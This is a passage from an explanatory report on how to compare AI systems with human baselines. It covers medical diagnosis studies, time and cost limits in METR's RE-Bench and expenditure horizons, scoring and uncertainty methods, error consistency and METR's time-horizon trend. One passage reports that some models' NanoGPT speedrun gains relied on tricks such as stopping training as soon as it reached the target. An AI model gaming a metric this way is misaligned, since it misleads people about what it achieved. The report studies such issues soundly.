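The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while these AI scores cover all 304. The AI systems tended to do slightly better on the newest cases, so this mismatch doesn't explain the gap. The panel doesn't explain it either, because o3 was already far ahead of the physicians without it. The panel mainly reduced the cost of the tests ordered.

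The most disputed condition was that the physicians could not use search engines, chatbots or other online sources. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, add that the physicians could not use colleagues or textbooks either, and say this was "to enable a fair comparison to raw human performance". Nori and colleagues also had a practical reason, which was that the cases are online and a physician with a search engine might have found the answer.

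The conditions were identical in one sense, since the models could only ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis. But a language model has much of the medical literature in memory, whereas a doctor learns part of it and looks up the rest. Banning books therefore deprives doctors of a large part of what they normally work with, while taking almost nothing from the model. The worry about exposure was legitimate, but it justified only a narrower ban. The researchers could have supplied textbooks and guidelines offline, without the journal's cases.

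Two other conditions probably lowered the physicians' score. Seventeen of the 21 worked in primary care, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the right comparison is a single physician or a hospital team. The instructions also differed. There was no time limit, but the researchers asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible during the study, which gave them a reason to hurry. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. The basic prompt instructed the models to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis.

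Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) argue in *AI vs doctors* that whether AI or doctors are better is the wrong question for healthcare, and object that bold claims of AI's superiority were based on unreviewed research. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that text-only tests make physicians compete on the AI's "home turf", and that declaring the AI the better diagnostician is like declaring that calculators have replaced mathematicians. The calculator comparison goes too far, because working out a diagnosis from written findings is a real part of a doctor's job. But doctors also examine patients and notice things that nobody has written down, which text-only tests can't measure.

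Some studies are less even-handed than Microsoft's. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), nine clinicians diagnosed 110 cases of rare disease "under identical conditions", without references or tools. The conditions were identical only among the clinicians. The AI system received the same patient records but could also look up medical knowledge. The comparison can't support a claim about ability, because only the AI system could look things up. It also can't support a claim about normal practice, because clinicians can normally look things up too.

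### What happens when doctors get their resources back

Although later studies used different cases and models, they suggest that books and search engines would have narrowed Microsoft's gap but not closed it. In one study, 46 doctors used conventional resources such as search engines to plan treatment for patients in five case studies. The doctors scored 34% and the AI scored 89%, Medical Brief reports.

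The same research included real emergency patients, and here the gap was much smaller. With the limited information available when patients arrived, OpenAI's o1 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 50% to 55% for the doctors. With more detail, o1 reached 82% and the doctors 70% to 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that this part of the research involved two experienced physicians, and that the model worked only from the health records available at the time. Real records are better evidence about hospital work than published puzzles, but two physicians are a very small human baseline.

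Normal conditions for doctors now often include AI. Wu and colleagues cite a figure of 66% for the share of American physicians who use language models. They therefore tested 101 physicians under three conditions, with each physician handling two cases in each:

- conventional resources, with no AI
- a chat window with GPT-5.4
- any resource the physician chose, including AI products

Physicians did better in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but those who had AI help still scored below the leading models working alone. Some physicians with access to the AI didn't use it, and those who did exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it per case. Physicians also often left out good suggestions that the AI had made. Wu and colleagues calculate that if the physicians had included those suggestions, their answers would have been better than both the AI's answers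 and the ones they gave. The scores therefore measure what physicians do with an AI tool in practice, which a hospital needs to know before buying one. They don't show the best that a physician and an AI could achieve together.

Testing the same people under both policies gives the most information. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), physicians first diagnosed each case from their own knowledge, then reconsidered it with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system. This measures both what the physicians know and what they can do with help. However, people may cling to a diagnosis they have already given, so the second answer could understate the benefit of the resources.

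### A human baseline with an AI assistant

AppSci-Bench, released in November 2026, went much further than Microsoft in the other direction. Its seven tasks resemble the work of an applied scientist who builds AI tools for companies. The builder interviews a simulated customer, explores the company's data and builds an AI agent, such as one that checks suppliers' invoices against contracts. The researchers then test the agent on new data.

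Srivastava and colleagues compared the results of two people who could use Claude Code with Opus 4.8 with those of Opus 4.8 working alone. Neither person had written the tasks. Both attempted all seven, with about four hours for each task.

| Task | Two people with Opus 4.8 | Their average | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
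| Finding policy violations | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions about sales data | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer service | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Across the seven tasks, the people working with Opus 4.8 averaged about 0.58 and the model alone about 0.54. These scores cannot show whether Opus 4.8 matches a human applied scientist, because the people used it too. They might have scored almost as well by entering the task and submitting the model's answer unchanged.

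The baseline can still help measure how much a person adds to the model. People seem to add a great deal on invoices and nothing on slides. They may have helped most by asking better questions, since they drew out 83% of the customer's requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 alone. For an employer who already gives engineers an AI assistant and wonders whether the engineers are still needed, this comparison is more useful than knowing what engineers could do unaided.

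The comparison can't separate the human contribution from the effect of the harness, because the people used Claude Code while the model's scores come from the researchers' own harness. Srivastava and colleagues also ran Opus 4.8 alone in Claude Code, and those runs would have made a better comparison. The model's figures also average only its successful builds, which makes it look better than it is. Results from two people who differ by 0.29 on a single task can't establish an average difference of 0.04.

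This kind of baseline also goes out of date quickly, because a new model changes the human score as well as the AI's. Researchers who want to follow progress over several years also need a baseline from people working without AI. The most useful design has three groups: people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI.

### How a time limit can pick the winner

*RE-Bench* (2024), by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, shows that the time allowed can determine whether AI agents or people score higher. It compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven research tasks in machine learning. When both had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. At eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. At 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents.

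METR (2026) compares the pattern to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement collects those quickly and then has little left to do, while people start slowly but keep finding new kinds.

RE-Bench's scores are out of date, because newer models make better use of long budgets. Opus 5.5 beat the best expert attempts in Jaffe and Sherburn's study, where both sides had 40 hours of computing. On those tasks, 43% of runs by Fable 5.1, a much newer model than GPT-5, improved their result after the first 30 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's runs.

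How the time is divided also affects results. *Infrathon* (2026), a test of speeding up AI infrastructure, compared one long run with the best result from two or four shorter runs that used the same total time. The long run won nine of 12 comparisons, but on the smallest kind of task, the best of four short runs did about 3% better. GPT-6 Astra did better with long runs on all six tasks, while the Claude model did better with short ones on three. Requiring everyone to work in a single session would therefore favour Astra.

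Equal limits also don't mean equal use. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that had a budget for model use, a budget for computing and a deadline. Both spent less than half of their model-use budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer rejected the paper again. A person in that position might have used the remaining time. Some testers tell the agent to continue whenever it stops early. That is reasonable if its future users would do the same, but the testers should set this rule beforehand and apply an equivalent one to people who want to leave early.

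Researchers can sometimes study several time limits without running new tests. *MentisOculi* (2026) did this with puzzles that people solve by picturing shapes in their minds. It counted a person's answer as correct only if it came within a chosen number of seconds, then repeated the calculation for different cut-offs. Google's Gemini 3 did about as well as people did with a cut-off between five and ten seconds. With enough time, people solved more than 60% of the hardest puzzles. This method probably underestimates how well people would do under short limits, because someone who knew they had only five seconds would have worked faster.

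### Slowing the machine or stopping the clock

Some tasks have to be done in real time. In January 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional players of StarCraft II, a fast strategy game, 5–0 each. Critics pointed out that it could take in the whole visible map at once, while people have to move a camera. It could also issue short bursts of precise commands faster than any person, so it was hard to tell how much of its success came from strategy.

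DeepMind placed limits on the next version, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). The program had to use a camera view and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. It still ranked above 99.8% of the game's officially ranked players. This result is much better evidence of strategic skill, although the limits don't remove the program's physical advantage completely. A program never misses what it aims at, so 22 of its actions may achieve more than 22 of a person's.

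Language models usually need the opposite allowance, because the game may move on while they are still thinking. Testers can pause the game while the model thinks to see whether it would choose well without time pressure. In *AutoPILOT*, pausing the clock improved the harness's success only slightly, since the harness already compensated for most of the delay. If pausing had made a large difference, the model's main weakness would have been slowness, which faster chips might fix.

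Whether to slow the AI system down or pause the task while it computes depends on the claim being tested. Burnell and colleagues suggest measuring speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware and network connections. But traffic doesn't pause while a self-driving car computes, so a safety test should include the car's delays.

### The expenditure horizon

Time is a poor measure for comparing AI systems with people when an hour of work costs very different amounts for each. METR therefore proposed comparing them by money spent. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person does on larger ones. The budget covers wages, running the model and computing for experiments.

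METR estimated the cost of human progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each record. From these, METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

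Six AI models then tried to improve on the record from March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000. METR reran their solutions many times, because a training run can be fast by luck. The apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a final improvement of about 1.5%. METR estimates that for $3,300 people would achieve about 1.3%, the same as Opus 4.8, but for $10,000 they would achieve about 4%, far more than the model did.

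A buyer should stop paying the agent before the horizon if people would achieve more for each extra dollar. Suppose an agent achieves 1% for its first $500 and 0.1% for each further $500, while people achieve 0.2% for every $500. The totals are equal at $4,500, where both have reached 1.8%. But after the first $500, each extra dollar buys twice as much from people, so the buyer should switch then, having saved $2,000 on the first 1%. METR calls this $2,000 the cost saving and considers it slightly closer to the agent's real economic value, but harder to estimate.

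The horizon also depends heavily on the human estimate, as METR shows by varying it:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold and reverses the order of the two models. The $14,400 figure is also more than METR planned to spend on any run, so it presumably relies on extending the curve.

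The true human cost may well be above $2,500, because the estimate leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on background thinking and discussion across 18 records. Spread evenly, those hours would add about 28 per record to the contributors' estimated average of 24 hours of direct work, which would make the agents look better by comparison. However, the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rest included tricks such as stopping training as soon as it reached the target, and excluding those changes would make the agents look worse.

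These results are best read as a demonstration of the method. The models are no longer the strongest, and METR tested only agents working alone, although many researchers now work with agents. The starting record already included some improvements made by AI, which left fewer easy ones to find.

The method stops working if people never catch up. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, an average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, while an average expert attempt cost $9,123, including wages. The model did better on average for about one-thirtieth of the price, so people were generally not better value at any budget in the tested range. Those tasks have quick, clear scores, which suits AI systems, and the result might not hold for research without them. METR accepts that the horizon becomes undefined when agents stay ahead. Researchers can then report how much it costs to get another 1% improvement from each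 side.

Jaffe and Sherburn's figures also show that matching one resource can leave another very unequal. Both sides had the same computing budget, yet the experts' attempts cost 32 times as much as Opus 5.5's. Which resource a firm would want matched depends on whether it is shorter of chips or money. With equal money, a firm could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times for each expert attempt, and the best of those runs would probably beat the model's average.

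### A procedure for designers

A designer can avoid most of these problems by setting a few rules before the test and recording how the score changes during it.

1. Write down the claim, and choose identical or normal conditions to suit it. List the instructions, tools and harness for each side, and give a reason for every difference. If the claim concerns both ability and practical results, test under both policies.
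2. Save each side's work at regular intervals, with the time and money spent so far. If the limits could change how people work, test separate groups who know their limit from the start.
3. Include all the spending. That means wages, model use, computing, failed attempts and the time of anyone who supervises the AI or checks its output.
4. Plot two charts, one of score against time and one of score against money, with a line for each side. Report where the lines cross, or that they don't cross within the range tested. Don't extend them beyond it.
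5. Fix the number of attempts beforehand, and whether the average or the best one counts. A system that solves a problem on 30% of its attempts will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time. People who get one attempt and have the same skill will score 30%.
6. If the best attempt counts, decide how each side will choose it without seeing the final score. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, people and models could see their scores on one set of data, but the result came from a second set whose scores they never saw.

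## Scoring both sides and stating the uncertainty

The method used to score the answers can decide which side wins. In a pub quiz, a player can outscore each member of another team and still lose to that team, because the team can use whichever member knows each answer.

### Three scores from the same people

Suppose five people each answer 70% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Their average score is 70%. A majority vote is right whenever at least three of them are right. The chance that exactly k of the five are right is

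C(5, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(5−k)

where C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from five. This gives 30.9% for three, 36.0% for four and 16.8% for five, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. All five are wrong on only 0.3^5 of the questions, or 0.24%, so at least one person is right 99.8% of the time.

A model that scores 80% beats the average but not the other two figures. The model's score also depends on the method if it gets five attempts with unrelated mistakes:

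| Method | People, each 70% accurate | Model, 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Average of single answers | 70% | 80% |
| Majority of five answers | 84% | 94% |
| At least one of five answers right | 99.8% | 99.97% |

The model leads in every row, but comparing scores from different rows can favour either side. For example, comparing the model's best of five attempts with people's average inflates the gap from 10 points to 30.

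Mistakes are rarely unrelated, especially when the same model makes all five attempts. If all five people had identical gaps in their knowledge, every figure in their column would be 70%. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether models could follow paths through pictures, with three runs per model. Each model tended to succeed and fail on the same pictures across runs. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours in 42% to 74% of cases. Researchers should therefore measure how much extra attempts help instead of calculating it from the score on one attempt.

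With some groups of people, it makes little difference whether we use their average score or score their majority answer. In *HEART-Bench*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four psychology undergraduates to choose how a fictional character would act, given some of the character's memories. The students averaged 80.8%, and at least three of the four answered correctly on 82.0% of the questions. The best model scored 64.0% on the same questions, well below both.

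Sometimes people's answers are used as the answer key for a model instead of being scored alongside the model's answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models' labels for texts first with individual people's labels and then with the majority's. The models' labels were the same both times, but their agreement with people was 0.08 higher on average when the majority's labels were used, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

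Averaging human scores suits a claim about a typical person, and taking a vote suits a claim about a panel. Counting a question as solved if anyone solves it suits a claim about what a group could achieve, provided the group can recognise the right answer. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, developers should justify any summary of human scores that is neither an average nor the measure used for the model.

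### Leaving out the people who failed

Suppose ten people try a task with a two-hour limit. Four finish, in 30, 45, 60 and 90 minutes, and six stop unsuccessfully at 120. Researchers often summarise times with a geometric mean, which multiplies n times together and takes the nth root, because very long times affect it less than an ordinary average. For the four who finished, it is

(30 × 45 × 60 × 90)^(1/4) ≈ 52 minutes

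The median over all ten people is more than 120 minutes, because over half of them hadn't finished by then. An AI agent that always finished in 70 minutes would look slower than people if judged by the first figure, though it would have beaten seven of the ten.

The other six would each have taken more than 120 minutes, but nobody knows how much more. Even if we count each of them as exactly 120, the geometric mean for all ten is 86 minutes, so the true mean must be higher. A shorter limit makes the bias worse. If everyone had stopped after an hour, only three people would have finished, and their geometric mean would be 43 minutes, so the task would look quicker only because the organisers had allowed less time.

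The 52-minute figure is still useful for estimating how long successful work takes, but it is misleading when presented as the time a typical person needs. ARC-AGI-3's median baseline and METR's geometric mean task times also leave out people who failed. A report should give the time limit and the number of people who tried and finished, and it can state the median as "more than 120 minutes".

Counting only successes can also make AI systems look better than they are. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate software, agents took 1.27 to 3.02 times as many actions as people on the tasks the agents solved. The three people in this comparison completed all 278 tasks, so it leaves out only the agents' failures, where the agents may have wasted the most actions.

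### Uncertainty from people, questions and repeated runs

If ten people average 70 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of their average is 15/√10, or 4.7 points. With so few people, a 95% interval extends about 2.26 standard errors either way, from about 59 to 81, so a model that scores 78 hasn't clearly beaten the human average. With 40 people and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about 65 to 75, and the model would be clearly ahead.

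The interval estimates the average of the group these people came from, assuming they were sampled at random. It doesn't show how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, about one person in six would score above 85. Cowley and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of variation, such as the standard deviation or a 95% interval. The standard deviation is probably more useful, because readers who also know the number of people can calculate the interval from it.

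The questions are a sample too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random selection from all the questions the test could have contained. If each answer is either right or wrong, a score of p on n questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, assuming the questions are unrelated. But one reading test that Miller examined has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and someone who misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Allowing for this tripled the standard error of a model's score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

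Models add further uncertainty because they can answer the same question differently each time. *evalci* (2026) warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several answers to each question reduces this variation, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is spread evenly from easy to hard, averaging two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Four answers cut it by half, and the reduction can never exceed two-thirds, however many answers are averaged.

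Some testers make a model's answers more consistent by having it always choose its most probable answer. Miller advises against this because it can change the average score and increase the variation between questions.

Published margins of error are often too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical tests of language models understate the standard error by 40% to 60%. If the reported standard error is half what it should be, the correct margin of error is twice the published one.

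Researchers can account for variation among both people and questions by repeatedly drawing new samples of both from the results. Peng and colleagues did this and got an interval of 74.8% to 86.3% for the students' average of 80.8%. This interval may still be too narrow, because four students are too few to show much about how people vary. Such intervals also don't account for the possibility that a test measures the wrong ability, which Burnell and colleagues list as a separate source of uncertainty.

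### Giving both sides the same questions

Giving people and a model the same questions ensures that neither side gets harder ones, and it also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model scores 80% and a person 70% on the same 100 questions:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 65 | 15 |
| Model wrong | 5 | 15 |

On 80 of the questions they had the same result, so the gap comes entirely from the other 20, of which the model won 15 and the person won 5. The standard error of the gap is

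√((0.15 + 0.05 − 0.10²)/100) ≈ 4.4 points

This makes the gap 10 points, give or take about 8.5, so the model is probably better on questions like these. Someone who knew only the two totals would have to combine their standard errors of 4.0 and 4.6 points. That gives a margin of about 12 points, which is too wide to rule out a tie.

This question-by-question comparison is called paired analysis. It helps most when the same questions are hard for both sides, because more of the results then match. With a group of people, researchers can use the share who got each question right. But paired analysis doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few people, so the interval must still include it.

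People can't always answer the whole test. Peng and colleagues gave their students only 150 of the 673 questions, then compared the students' scores with the model's score on those 150.

### "Superhuman" scores on language tests

Many earlier claims of superhuman performance relied on much looser comparisons. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) examines how researchers obtained the human baselines for popular language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, the best systems outscored people on six of the ten tasks.

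On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only 3% to 40% of the test questions, while the systems answered all of them. On one of these tasks, BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, people scored 89.0% on 100 questions and the best system scored 92.4% on all 3,245. The human score alone has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the system's 3.4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

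The human scores were also calculated in different ways. Most SuperGLUE tasks used a majority vote, but one averaged individual scores. The first version of SQuAD, another reading benchmark, compared one person's answer with other people's answers, which probably understated human performance. Like Cowley and colleagues a year earlier, Tedeschi and colleagues found that many benchmarks barely described the people tested. They recommend publishing every person's answers, so that others can recalculate the score another way.

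Tedeschi and colleagues also found mistakes in the answer keys. One passage reports that an art collector died at 81, but the key accepts "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" and rejects "81". Another task asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers chose six examples from this task and asked 25 people at a conference to judge them. The majority disagreed with the key on three. Because the researchers chose the examples, the results don't show how common such disagreements are across the test.

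Faulty marking limits the score even a perfect test taker can get, as with SWE-bench Verified. If 10% of the answers in the key to a yes/no test are wrong, someone who knows every true answer will score 90%. If neither side can predict the faulty answers, the errors also shrink the gap between the two sides' scores, so a real difference of 10 points shows up as 8.

The distortion can be greater when a system has learned the key's mistakes from similar training questions. A person who gives the true answer 95% of the time will score 86% on this test. A system that gives the true answer to only 90% of the sound questions will also score 86% if it reproduces the key's mistakes on half of the faulty ones. If it reproduces all of them, it will score 91%, more than someone who knows every true answer.

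When Nangia and Bowman kept only the questions on which all five people answering agreed, people's advantage over the systems grew by more than 3 points on average. This selection was bound to favour people, since answers that five people agree on are more likely to be right. But on some tasks the systems scored lower on these clear questions than on the full test, which suggests they had learned quirks of the answer key.

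These flaws undermine the claim that systems had surpassed people, but they don't show that people were still better, as Tedeschi and colleagues acknowledge. The systems were much weaker than today's.

### Equal scores with different mistakes

Two test takers who each score 80% on 100 questions may miss the same 20 questions or have no mistakes in common. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes overlap beyond what their scores alone would produce:

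error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement is the share of questions that both sides get right or both get wrong. If each side answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If the observed agreement is 74%, error consistency is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. In this case, the two sides missed seven questions in common, compared with the four expected by chance. An error consistency of 0 means that mistakes overlap only by chance, and 1 means that both sides fail on exactly the same questions.

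*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to interpret the value of 0.19. When both sides are equally accurate, we would expect this value if one side copied 19% of its results from the other and got the rest independently.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used error consistency to compare people with image-recognition networks. In one experiment, each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Error consistency averaged 0.33 between people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, was no more consistent with people than ResNet-50 was, but its consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.71. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. High consistency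 would not have proved that they use the same strategy, because different strategies can fail on the same pictures.

Unequal accuracy can also lower error consistency. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) argues that this partly explains the low consistency that Geirhos and colleagues found. If a person gets 72% of the pictures right and a model gets 95%, their error consistency can't exceed about 0.24, even if the person misses every picture the model misses. The measure is also imprecise on small tests. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each side, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. When they reanalysed earlier results, they confirmed that people resembled each other more than networks resembled people, but many of the differences between networks could have been due to chance.

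By 2026, some models made mistakes much more like people's. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes of objects such as bears and trucks. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the ten people, who averaged 72%. Only four of those 34 matched the average error consistency between people, which was 0.49. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest consistency of the four.

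The limit of 0.24 in the example above shows that error consistency is only partly independent of accuracy, although Athreya and Malladi argue that the two can vary independently. Some of the other 30 models may have scored lower because they made too few mistakes. This can't be the whole explanation, because several models matched the leading four in accuracy but made less human-like mistakes. With only 80 pictures, the exact ranking is uncertain.

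Whether an AI system should make the same mistakes as people depends on its use. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for human participants needs it to fail where they fail, but an employer who wants a system to check people's work needs it to succeed where they fail. If a person and a system each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, they will both miss 20 questions if their mistakes are identical, but only about four if their mistakes are unrelated.

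## Using human working time to track and forecast progress

A score out of 100 stops showing progress once models get close to 100, so forecasters need a scale with no upper limit to follow models over many years. The time people take to do a task is one such scale. Signposts on mountain paths similarly often give walking time instead of distance. "Summit, 3 hours" combines distance, slope and rough ground in a single number, but that number depends on which walkers the signmakers had in mind.

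METR similarly measures tasks by how long they take skilled people, then finds the length of task each AI model can handle. Its chart of the results is now among the most cited evidence about the pace of AI progress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project have called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

### From timed people to a time horizon

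*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take people seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and include fixing bugs and speeding up programs. The last seven are RE-Bench's research tasks, which count as eight hours each. A program marks every task.

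The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people do each task against the clock, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. On most of the longer tasks, they earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others.
2. The researchers take the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the task's length is (40 × 60 × 90)^(1/3), or 60 minutes.
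3. The model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
4. The researchers fit a curve to the model's success rates and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That length is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve is a logistic one, an S-shape that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

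This simplifies to

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the predictions are:

| Task length | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

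This model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon means that a model has about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't account for the cost of the work, which METR's expenditure horizon measures. The 50% is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and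 had mixed results on the rest.

By this method, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that the horizons had doubled every 207 days (roughly seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Whose two hours?

Most of the human times for the longer tasks come from contractors, all professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR accepts that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster.

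The contractors also had little context. Someone who maintains a program knows where its past bugs were, how the code fits together and whether colleagues would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. Most jobs depend heavily on this kind of knowledge, but METR designs its tasks to require little of it.

Kwa and colleagues gave contractors five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. In one case, a program had stopped because it couldn't find the file for a chart. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes, and a contractor took 81. On a harder issue, a maintainer needed 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a fix that still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it.

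AI agents succeeded about as often as we would expect from the contractors' times, and less often than we would expect from the maintainers' times. So on an existing project, a model with a two-hour horizon should have about an even chance of completing a job that takes an outsider two hours, but a maintainer might finish that job in 7 to 24 minutes. A job that takes the maintainer two hours would count as a 10-to-36-hour task on METR's scale.

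Five issues are too few to establish the ratio, and an experienced employee would have no such advantage on a self-contained puzzle. But the direction of the difference is clear enough to affect how people use the horizon. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. An employer who wants to know whether AI could do an experienced employee's work would need that employee's times instead.

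### The attempts that failed

On the 97 tasks of mixed length, METR kept 286 of about 460 human attempts. It dropped failed attempts and those with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Counting only successes makes tasks look shorter, which makes models' horizons look shorter too.

Kwa and colleagues did this for two reasons. They couldn't collect nearly enough attempts at each task to estimate how people's chances of success improve with time. They also thought that many failures had causes that wouldn't apply to a model. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. The pay added to these failures, because a contractor could often earn more by guessing quickly or by giving up and moving to a more suitable task.

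This makes the comparison uneven, because the horizon counts the model's failures but not people's. If people finish 40% of eight-hour tasks and a model finishes 45%, the model is ahead. Yet its 50% horizon is probably less than eight hours, so a reader may conclude that it can't do such tasks. Plotting both success rates at each task length would avoid this.

Kwa and colleagues calculated the contractors' own 50% horizon using the same method they use for models. It was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task. o3's horizon was 110 minutes, which, taken literally, would mean that AI had overtaken these professionals by 2025. METR says that the pay scheme made the human figure artificially low and that the two horizons aren't directly comparable.

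This reply is reasonable for people who gave up early to earn more elsewhere, because their failures are weak evidence of what they could have done. It is weaker for people who lacked the expertise, because models can lack expertise too, and a firm that hires a contractor also risks getting someone who lacks it. The question matters most for the longest tasks, where people often succeeded less than half the time and which are now needed to test the strongest models. METR could largely settle the question by paying a new group in a way that rewards persistence, then publishing their success rates beside the models'.

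### The November 2026 update

METR reported that by early 2026, models had nearly saturated even an expanded set of about 230 tasks. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that any horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

In November, METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The new suite has more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human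 Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier estimate for Opus 4.6, since a horizon of 12 hours in February that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 46 hours by September. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that many other rates would also fit.

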